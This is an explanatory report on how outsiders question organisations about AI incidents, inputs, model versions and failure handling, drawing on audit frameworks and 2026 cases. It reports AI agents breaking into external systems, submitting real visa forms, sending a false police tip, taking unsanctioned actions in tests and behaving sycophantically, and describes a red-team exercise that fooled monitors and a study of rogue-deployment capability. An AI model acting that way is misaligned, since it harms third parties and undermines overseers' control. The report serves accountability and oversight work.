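# Accountability questions about AI system incidents, inputs and model versions

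## Who asks the questions, and about what

Accountability questions about AI are questions that outsiders ask an organisation about an AI system it runs. These outsiders may be regulators, courts, auditors, safety researchers, journalists or customers who have lost money. They ask what went wrong, what input the system had received at the time, exactly which version was running, and how the organisation deals with failures.

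People have to ask about AI incidents because little of the evidence is public. Several groups keep databases of incidents, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that these draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, which leave out the logs and system details that would show a cause. A customer usually has only a screenshot, while the organisation running the system holds some of the logs and details, and the company that built the underlying model may hold the rest.

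### Accountability as a relation

In everyday use, "accountability" often means little more than good conduct. Bovens criticised this loose usage in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance, and proposed a narrower meaning, in which accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist.

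The relation has three steps. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and, after a failure, gives its reasons. The forum then questions the actor, and may doubt the information, the conduct or both. Finally, the forum passes judgment. A later chapter on the subject, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, gives much the same steps as the usual breakdown of the relation.

Bovens makes the possibility of consequences part of the definition of accountability. Nobody has to impose a penalty, but if none could ever follow, the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad press, and can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone, but a parliament that reads the ombudsman's findings can put pressure on a minister.

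A company does not meet this standard just by publishing a long document about how it tested its model, because doing so gives no particular body the right to question the company. Bovens counts transparency as only a precondition of accountability, and much outside scrutiny of AI has not yet gone beyond it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments of the leading AI companies still rely on public information and public products. When a company does give more access, it typically does so under a private contract and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result.

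### Who answers and who asks

The deployer usually has to answer the questions. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to users, and a provider is one that develops and supplies the model or system. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own models.

The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, as the text stood in May 2026, a deployer is a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Because the definition includes having a system developed, a shop that hires a contractor to build an assistant and puts its own brand on it may be a provider in law. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the level of control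 or involvement that triggers provider status in such cases needs careful analysis.

For someone trying to find out what happened, who has which record matters more than the legal label. The deployer knows its customers, its own documents and what its staff did. The provider knows how it trained the model and when it last changed it. Each will therefore often refer questions to the other, sometimes with good reason. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about audits, arguing that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's frontier model (one at or near the state of the art) is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model too.

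The people who ask these questions need different things. Evaluators test what a system does or how risky it is, so they first need the system itself and certainty about which version they are testing. Auditors check an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria. They rely on samples of routine records, such as approvals, logs, minutes and staff interviews, to learn how the organisation behaves in an ordinary month.

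An investigator, by contrast, needs to know nearly everything about one event and not much about anything else. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises trying to understand the agents' behaviour, mostly over a single week. METR, the research organisation that led the work, put OpenAI's own investigation process out of scope, though an auditor might well have started there (METR, 2026).

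The same people can do more than one of these jobs. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include reviews triggered by serious incidents, in which an auditor does much of an investigator's work. What people can establish also depends on their access. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe three rough levels of access. Outside researchers and users typically have "black-box" access, meaning they can send the system text and read what comes back. Trusted third-party auditors tend to get a partial view of the inside, and the company's own teams can see everything. People with only black-box access can show that a system fails, but it is much harder for them to show why.

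### What a deployed system consists of

Suppose an online shoe shop has an assistant on its website. A customer asks whether she can still return boots she bought seven weeks ago, and the assistant promises her a full refund, although the shop's policy allows returns only within thirty days. She posts the boots back at her own expense, and the shop refuses to pay.

Asked what happened, the shop names the model that its assistant runs on. This is true and nearly useless, because the model is only one part of what the customer was talking to:

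- The model is the trained network that produces the text. Its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, fix its behaviour. It may have received the right policy and misread it.
- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the deployer or provider places before every request. The shop's prompt may still mention last winter's extended returns period.
- Retrieved data is whatever the software looks up and hands to the model, here the returns policy. It may have fetched the page for another country.
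- Tools let the system act or fetch live information, for instance by looking up an order. If the lookup failed, the model never received the purchase date.
- Scaffolding is the software around the model that assembles all this text, runs the tools and filters the replies. It may have cut a long policy page short just before the sentence about thirty days.
- Human reviewers, where there are any, check or approve what comes out. Somebody may have clicked "approve" two hundred times that afternoon.

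Ezell and colleagues describe a close parallel to the failed lookup. Their example is a customer-support agent (an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on its surroundings, usually through software). It gives good personalized advice as long as it can reach the customer's order history, but the service holding that history limits how many requests it will accept. When the agent reaches the limit, it sometimes falls back on generic advice, even though the model hasn't changed.

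All six explanations are consistent with the same model name, but they require different repairs. One requires a new line in a prompt, another a higher request limit, and another fewer approvals per reviewer. Vadlamani and colleagues make the general point that failures can come from other parts of the system or from how the parts fit together, and they say an audit should also examine the people who act on a model's output. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging the whole system by one part an "abstraction error".

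A model can also change while its name stays the same. Ezell and colleagues recount two cases from 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version, still called GPT-4o, flattered users so much that OpenAI itself called it sycophantic. OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had gone wrong in combination. In May, a change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. To understand the first case, an outsider needs a more exact identifier than the product name. In the second, even a perfect identifier for the model would not have helped, because the relevant change was in the prompt.

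A model version is one fixed set of weights with a unique identifier. A system version is that model version together with the prompt, scaffolding, settings, filters, data sources and tools in use at a given moment. System versions can be short-lived, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

### Incidents and near misses

Whether the boots case was an "incident" depends on the definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has one that many others borrow. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm here means injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect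 basic rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the source of that definition, settles some borderline cases. It counts financial loss as harm to property, psychological harm as harm to health, and deliberate misuse as use. The case of the boots is therefore an incident, though a very small one.

The definition does not mention fault, and it does not require a malfunction, since "use" is enough. An assistant that correctly repeats an out-of-date policy works as its builders intended but still costs the customer her postage. A company that calls something an incident concedes only that harm occurred and that its system had a part in it, though many legal departments seem to fear that it concedes more.

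The OECD defines a hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. If an employee had noticed the promise and written to the customer before she went to the post office, that would have been a near miss. The outdated page in the shop's files was a hazard before anybody asked about boots. The distinction affects what an outsider should ask for, because a company that counts only incidents can report none for a year in which its staff caught the same error every week. Ezell and colleagues note that aviation and healthcare collect reports of both accidents and near misses.

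The severity of an incident also matters, because EU reporting duties concern only what the AI Act calls a "serious incident": death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights. One refused refund would not trigger them. But Perset and Aranda allow that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one, and an outsider cannot tell whether a wrong promise is an isolated error or the first of ten thousand.

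### Four families of question

What outsiders need to ask falls into four families. The examples below stay with the shoe shop.

| Family | Two sample questions |
|---|---|
| Incidents | What did the assistant promise, when, and what did the customer lose by it? How many other customers received the same promise? |
| Inputs | What instructions, documents and order records did the system receive before it replied? Did any of them come from outside the company, where a stranger could have altered them? |
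| Failure handling | What does the assistant do when an order lookup fails? Who can correct a wrong promise, and how long did that take the last time? |
| Model versions | Which model version, system prompt and settings were running at the minute of the reply? What had changed since the assistant last answered this question correctly, and who approved the change? |

"Inputs" covers much more than the words the customer typed. The AI Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output, which includes stored memory from earlier conversations and the results that tools return.

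The official reporting forms cover these questions only partly. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) sorted 88 possible criteria into eight dimensions and then cut them to 29. Of the two dimensions whose names resemble the families above, "data and input" describes the data chosen to train the system, and "AI model" covers the type of model, whether it can go on evolving, and who has the right to use it. Neither description mentions what the system received when it failed. This is a reasonable choice for a form that anyone, including a customer, should be able to fill in. Perset and colleagues say that policymakers may want further information, for example about causes, from people with privileged access. The four families of questions are mostly addressed to those people.

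An answer in one family is hard to use without answers in the other three. The account of the incident gives the time and conversation needed to find the right entries in a log with millions of lines. Those entries show what the system received, but a different version can reply differently to the same inputs, so Ezell and colleagues treat complete inputs and the exact version as both necessary for reconstructing an event. A list of versions is likewise of little use without the date of the incident. Failure handling affects the other three families. The error message from a failed order lookup is itself an input to whatever the model writes next, and a repair creates a new version with faults of its own. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) lists responses to incidents, along with data updates and retraining, among the points at which things go wrong. If the shop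 gives its customers and staff no way to report a wrong promise, it may not know that an incident occurred.

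## What makes an answer adequate

An adequate answer is specific, complete, recorded at the time, traceable to its source, unaltered and open to checking. The stakes determine how strictly an outsider should apply these six tests. The table applies them to the question of what the shop's assistant received before it promised the refund on the boots.

| Test | An answer that fails | An answer that passes |
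|---|---|---|
| Specific | "The assistant works from our returns policy." | "At 14:32 on 3 March it received the page headed 'Winter returns', which allows sixty days." |
| Complete | The shop hands over the policy page alone. | The shop hands over the page, the system prompt, the conversation and the failed order lookup, and admits that it did not keep the assistant's stored memory. |
| Recorded at the time | In May, an employee recalls that the winter page was probably still in use. | The software wrote a log entry as it fetched the page. |
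| Traceable | A letter from customer services summarises what happened. | The letter cites the conversation number and the log entries behind each statement. |
| Unaltered | The shop sends a spreadsheet that several employees have tidied since the complaint. | The shop sends a copy of the log that matches one stored that day outside the team's control. |
| Open to checking | "Our engineers have looked into it." | The customer's expert may search the log herself and run the request again. |

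A general answer can be true of the system but useless for explaining a particular event. If a shop's AI assistant misinformed a customer because it used the wrong returns policy, saying that it works from a returns policy is true but doesn't explain the error.

Completeness is harder to judge, because a list doesn't show what is missing from it. City & State (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to self-report the AI tools they use. A spokesperson for the city's technology office pointed out that the office's latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but nobody can work out from that number how many the agencies left out.

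Records made at the time matter because people forget and change jobs. For *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff about a system for allocating housing assistance. Three successive teams had worked on it, and one user struggled to answer questions about work from long ago. Records can also be deleted before anyone needs them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives a made-up but realistic audit finding in which a company purges conversation data under its normal retention rules before the investigation starts. The investigators can't find the cause, even though nobody hid anything.

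Traceability lets an outsider trace a summary back to the original, and the test for alteration is whether the original has been changed. Openness to checking matters most of the six tests, because without it an outsider has only the company's word that the answer passes the other five.

### From assertion to tested record

Suppose the shop says it reviews every wrong promise its assistant makes. On its own, this is only an assertion. A written policy requiring such reviews is somewhat better, because it shows that somebody decided on them and gives the outsider a standard to hold the shop to. Review tickets from last March, with names and dates, are better still, because they are an operating record showing that at least some reviews took place. The strongest answer is a record an outsider has tested, for example by picking twenty wrong promises from the conversation log and looking for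 a ticket for each.

Auditors similarly distinguish between the design of a control and its operation. A control can be well designed even if nobody follows it. Gomez and colleagues cite the audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which auditors looked at daily practice and found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might want into four kinds. Structural information, such as organisation charts and safety policies, provides evidence of intent rather than behaviour. Procedural information covers the documents that turn policy into working steps. Operational information includes interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, and technical information includes logs, test results and model weights. The four kinds are not quite ranked by strength, because an interview counts as operational information even when an employee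 is only asserting what the usual routine is.

The paper's most useful table for an outsider pairs thirteen kinds of evidence with a test for each. For a company's safety framework, the auditor looks for documented occasions when the framework led the company to stop or materially change a deployment. For board minutes, the auditor checks whether any deployment went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. For incident reports, the auditor looks for resulting changes to the model, the controls or the policy. For model weights, the auditor checks cryptographically that the company deployed the same version it tested. These tests are illustrations, and the paper does not try them on a company. But they are better than asking whether a company has a safety framework, because a company can't pass them by writing a better framework.

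### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors need evidence that is "sufficient", meaning there is enough of it, and "appropriate", meaning it is relevant and reliable. A thousand review tickets may be enough, but they are not very reliable if the shop picked them itself. An auditor can rely on one verified log entry but can learn little from it about ten thousand other conversations.

With enough good evidence, an auditor can give "reasonable assurance", which means high confidence but not certainty. "Limited assurance" is weaker and reflects less work or less access. A limited assurance report usually says that the auditor noticed nothing wrong, while a reasonable assurance report usually says that the controls worked. Gomez and colleagues want auditors who cannot get technical access to offer only limited assurance and to explain how the lack of access affects their conclusions. They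 cite METR's review of how OpenAI had tested whether outsiders could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to be dangerous. METR worked only from documents, so it could judge the method but not test the model.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading AI developers.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks. The auditor can query the system and read company documents, and takes the company's statements largely on trust. | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
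| AAL-2, moderate | Several months. The auditor sees non-public material, including the company's detailed argument that its system is safe, and gathers direct evidence. | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. The auditor can inspect the inside of every model, training data and detailed logs, examine any decision, interview all relevant staff and read internal safety communications. | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
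| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independently chosen teams have full access, including to weights, deployment settings and tamper-evident logs, and inspect sites at short notice. | Evasion techniques that nobody foresaw |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. As of January 2026, they considered the top two levels infeasible. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

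The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for this report's four families of questions, because an AAL-1 auditor relies mainly on what the company claims. A company can therefore hide something and still get a clean result. An AAL-2 auditor no longer relies mainly on those claims, and also verifies that the system examined is the one the company deploys.

### What happens when assessors ask

There is little evidence on how well question-based assessment works. Kim and colleagues built a prototype for third-party assurance, meaning an outside review of how an organisation built a system and how the system turned out. The assessor interviews people in up to six roles. The assessor asks leaders, for example, what would make them shut the system down and how they track incidents. Developers explain how they chose their data, model and performance measures. Deployers, here the people who pilot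 the system and fit it into existing work, explain how they monitor it and know when to roll it back to an earlier version.

The assessor then grades each topic from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for process and once for outcome. On responding to harm, for example, a team reaches the second of the four outcome grades if it has a rollback procedure, even if it has never tested it. To reach the third, it must have tested the procedure and assigned the roles. The assessor bases the process grades on the interviews and is supposed to base the outcome grades on data, code, models and documents.

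Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems. They interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, and seven about the housing system, which a public agency was still testing. The interviews revealed problems with both. A leader at the firm said the tagging tool came from the business's eagerness to show it was doing something with AI, and a designer said they had built something nobody was asking for. A user of the housing system wanted concrete information about its effects on people and had no way to get it.

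Six experts also assessed the prototype after a short presentation and mostly found it comprehensive and usable. But some expected assessors to differ in their judgements, and one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

These results suggest that interviews with people in different roles can reveal problems that a single official answer would miss. They don't show that the grades are accurate. Kim and colleagues collected no data, performance records or documentation in either pilot, so they had nothing to check people's answers against. On a strict reading of their own rules, such an assessment would be rated "inadequate access", the lowest of four overall ratings.

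METR had much better access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which combined company answers with METR's own tests. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it.

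Testing monitors can reveal more than asking a company about them, because the company can only describe them in reply. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The exercise also found, reassuringly, that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they could cover a model's written reasoning. A questionnaire would probably have revealed neither result.

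Some of the report's evidence still consisted of the companies' own statements. One reason METR gave for trusting the models' written reasoning was that the companies said they had not intentionally trained it to look legible. METR had other evidence on this point, including experiments and information about how the models were built, but it is hard for outsiders to check what a company did not do in training.

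METR also acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own non-public information and, until they approved its release, leave the exercise silently. Readers therefore can't rule out that another company took part and left. METR also omitted some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It takes no payment for this work. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise for August to October 2026.

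### The same companies, checked twice

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a bias audit and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law of this kind for commercial products, and notes that the audits measure only one type of bias, by race and gender. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70, below the 0.80 that auditors commonly treat as a warning sign.

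New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of that enforcement. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews.

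The 17 instances are potential violations, and some may have innocent explanations, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. Both teams checked the same companies against the same law, so most of the difference must come from how they checked. An answer that can be checked is of little use if the person checking it does a poor job.

The department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It has also gained money and staff, and WilmerHale expects its enforcement in general to become more aggressive (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026).

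### Do questionnaires reward paperwork?

Critics worry that questionnaires reward whoever writes the best documents. Kim and colleagues share this concern, and their own prototype illustrates it. Their grading has a row for documentation at every stage of a system's life, and a single bottom grade caps the overall rating at the second-lowest level. A small team with a safe system would therefore do badly if it had no paperwork. A large company could have its compliance department fill in every row without changing anything the system does.

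The usual reply is that assessors can scale the depth of their work to the stakes. A case about a pair of boots does not justify a $300,000 assessment. The log entry, the system prompt and the policy page would settle most of it, and the shop could send them in an afternoon. A hospital or a frontier developer should expect interviews, samples that the assessor chooses, and tests of the system.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because somebody has to judge the stakes before knowing the answers. It also relies on the assessor to investigate further when an answer looks weak, which New York's department mostly did not do until the Comptroller's audit.

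A better defence is to ask about specific cases. A company can answer "Do you have a process for correcting wrong promises?" with a policy document. If a policy is all it has, it cannot answer "Show us the last five wrong promises, and when you corrected each one", which takes little more effort to ask. The company could still pick five flattering cases, so the outsider should choose them when the stakes justify the effort.

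## Questions about incidents

A shop can show its last five wrong promises only if it keeps a list of them. Before anyone complained, the shop chose what to call an incident, who would look for incidents and how hard they would look, and the contents of the list depend on those choices. Outsiders should ask about them before asking how many incidents there have been.

### What the deployer counts

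The OECD's definition requires harm, so it leaves out near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, uses a looser definition. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) gives it as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred.

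Some events are incidents under one definition but not the other. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents cybersecurity challenges with live internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents "took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The attempts failed and, to the institute's knowledge, caused no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). That looks like a near miss under the OECD's definition, but the public AI Incident Database lists it as *Incident 1633*.

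Outsiders should therefore ask for the written definition, and for the one in force when the event happened. Sometimes there may be none. In September 2026 outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, where OpenAI's agents had been writing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, and promised a framework within weeks for reporting misaligned behaviour. Without published rules, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had broken any by not disclosing the episode.

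Companies also need a rule for what counts as one incident. A fault in one test scenario built by Irregular, a firm that makes security tests for AI developers, led models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to breach real systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told all four companies in late July and that they disclosed separately. Irregular maintains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the later disclosures "are not materially separate incidents" from the first, but Anthropic alone counts four. The total is therefore one if you count causes, four if you count companies, and at least seven if you add Anthropic's four to one for each of the other companies.

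Irregular has an obvious interest in the lowest number, though an engineer could reasonably use that number too, since a single repair fixed the cause. An organisation whose systems a model broke into will want its own case counted. It is best to ask for both the number of causes and the number of cases. In the shoe shop, for example, one outdated page might have produced 42 wrong promises.

### Out of how many, and who was looking

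Suppose one shop's staff review all 10,000 of its conversations and report 12 incidents. A second shop reviews none of its 1,000,000 conversations and reports 3 incidents, all from customer complaints. The first shop's rate is 1,200 incidents per million conversations and the second's is 3 per million, so the second shop looks 400 times safer.

The comparison is worthless, because the number of incidents a shop counts depends on three things:

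incidents counted = number of uses × true incident rate × share of incidents detected

Suppose the first shop's reviewers catch nearly everything. If one wronged customer in 400 complains to the second shop, that shop really had 1,200 incidents and the two assistants are equally bad. If only one in 4,000 complains, the second assistant is ten times worse. The second shop's records don't show which complaint rate is closer to the truth.

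The second shop could find out fairly cheaply by reviewing 10,000 of its conversations, picked at random. If its staff found no incidents, a standard statistical rule of thumb (divide three by the sample size) would put the true rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. That limit is a quarter of the first shop's rate, so the second shop could fairly claim to be safer. The claim would still depend on the reviewers' ability to recognise wrong promises. Random selection matters for the first shop too. If its staff chose their 10,000 conversations because the customers sounded angry, 12 incidents would overstate the problem.

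Comparing counts from different companies is misleading for the same reason. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 24 incidents from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may mostly reflect how much each company publishes, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often. The paper says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

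Even a count with a proper denominator can be misread. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The institute's paper, as Willison quotes it, counts 19 instances across 122 attempts, and the AI Incident Database attributes 17 of the 19 to Mythos 5. These figures are compatible if Anthropic counted runs and the institute counted actions, since one run can contain several actions. In that case, dividing 19 by 122 does not give the share of attempts that went wrong.

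The 21% figure is also weak evidence about ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. A company may argue that those safeguards would have stopped the behaviour, as Anthropic did about three earlier incidents. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs. To check this claim, somebody would have to run the same tests with the safeguards on and publish how many runs went wrong.

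### Who was harmed, and when each fact became known

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about twenty feet. Cruise's written report to the federal road-safety regulator the next day left out the dragging.

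Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate Cruise's response, reported in January 2024 that senior staff already knew of the dragging when they met regulators on 3 October. They had planned to let a video show it, but connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive. In an agreement with US prosecutors in November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine.

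The omission was short, but it left out the part of the incident for which Cruise's software was most clearly responsible. Another driver had caused the first collision, while the software made the taxi pull over. A regulator who asks only "Describe the collision" invites this kind of answer. It is safer to ask what the system did from the first sign of trouble until people had it under control, and what further harm followed the initial event.

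The Cruise case also shows why an outsider needs two timelines, one of what happened and one of who knew about it. The second should record when each important fact reached the company, who learned it, and when the company passed it on. With both timelines, a regulator could have seen that people at Cruise knew about the dragging before the meetings and that the written report omitted it.

The delays were much longer for Anthropic's visa applications, and most of the delay came before the company knew about them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said that a model under test had submitted one non-immigrant visa application in May and 19 in August, through the public form on the department's website. According to the government, Anthropic did not discover the incidents it disclosed until late September.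 It told the department on 8 October and published a report the next day.

The May application went unnoticed for about four months, during which the model submitted 19 more. An outsider should ask why nothing flagged the first one, since an alert in May might have prevented the rest. The outsider should ask separately about the week or two between discovery and notification, because that delay may have a different explanation. Staff may have been checking the facts or arguing about whom to tell.

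Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this type of case as "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The company withheld the names of the organisations involved and limited the detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified every government agency concerned. The public learned of the split between May and August from the State Department official. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, adds that the applications were incomplete and that the agents submitted them after practice environments failed to load. Those two details are less certain because the official's account does not include them.

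Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. The State Department official gave some support for this in the case of the visa forms, saying that the department had processed none of them and that its systems were never compromised. But the same disclosure covered a false tip about a homicide that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia, and only the police know how many hours they spent on it. A deployer's estimate of harm to other people is a starting point, which the people harmed should have a chance to correct.

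### How far back the search went

When a company finds one incident, outsiders need to know whether it looked for others. Anthropic gave an unusually good description of its search after the failures in Irregular's tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July.

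That scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering material to share with METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

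Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the method works, at least for similar incidents. It is weaker evidence that the method catches unfamiliar kinds of failure, and the second pass covered only transcripts that the first had flagged. Later in September, Anthropic discovered the visa applications, which it regards as significantly less severe than the four break-ins. This and the earlier statement can both be true because the earlier one was qualified by severity, but a reader who took it to mean "nothing else happened" was wrong.

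A company's answer about its search for incidents should state which records it searched, over what period, by what method, and how serious a case had to be to count. It should also list the records the company could not search. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it had to prepare transcripts for someone else, which is a good reason to ask for the material as well as the result.

### What an incident report should contain

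The first six rows below are basic fields from the OECD's common reporting framework. The remaining rows cover information that usually only the deployer has. The entries continue the case of the boots, with invented details.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Description | The assistant promised a full refund on boots bought seven weeks earlier. The policy allows thirty days. |
| Date and place | 3 March, 14:32, on the shop's website |
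| Organisations and system | The shop, the model's provider, and the assistant's name and version |
| Task and autonomy | Answering customers' questions. Nobody checks replies before they go out. |
| Type and severity of harm | Financial and minor: $14 in return postage |
| People affected | One customer complained. Another 41 received the same promise. |
| Detection | The customer's complaint on 12 March. No monitor flagged the reply. |
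| Uses and reviews | 52,000 conversations since 1 February, of which staff reviewed 400 at random |
| When facts became known | Customer services learned of the promise on 12 March. The web team found the outdated page on 14 March. |
| Who was told, and when | The provider on 15 March, and the other 41 customers on 20 March |
| Search for similar cases | Every conversation since the winter policy ended on 1 February, for any promise beyond thirty days |
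| Still unknown | Whether any of the 41 had already paid for postage |

The last row protects honest companies. Cruise had to report within a day, when some facts about any accident will still be missing. A company that marks a field as unknown and fills it in later gives the regulator useful information, but if it leaves the field out, the regulator cannot tell whether the company didn't know the answer or was hiding it.

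### What public databases lack

Most public entries contain little of the information needed for the lower half of that table, because news articles rarely say how many times a system ran without trouble or how its operator searched for similar cases. Entries can also contain small errors. The AI Incident Database gives 26 July as the start of the British agents' unsanctioned actions, while the institute's own paper gives 25 July. Richards and colleagues add that the database favours surprising or controversial events, draws almost entirely on English-language media, and gets many of its reports from a few prolific submitters. Its totals therefore depend more on what people report than on how many incidents occur.

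Some incidents are exceptions because an official body investigates them. Richards and colleagues cite the first case in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Regulators published detailed findings, which allowed an academic to later identify 24 sources of risk from public documents. For most incidents, nobody publishes anything comparable.

The database's editors tried to fill the gap by collecting official responses. Since 2023 they have tagged reports in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledges an incident, ideally with an explanation. Richards and colleagues tested how well this had worked. They downloaded the database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and classified the incidents by who built the system, who deployed it and who suffered harm. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents that had at least one tagged response.

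The editors had tagged 163 reports, but 97% of them did not meet the database's own definition. Only five were official responses that a company had volunteered. Many of the rest described what victims, parents or legislators did. Others quoted companies answering a journalist or regulator, often to blame somebody else. For example, after a hospital algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could tailor it. In the five official responses, companies promised improvement but, in the researchers' reading, did not explain what they were learning or would do differently.

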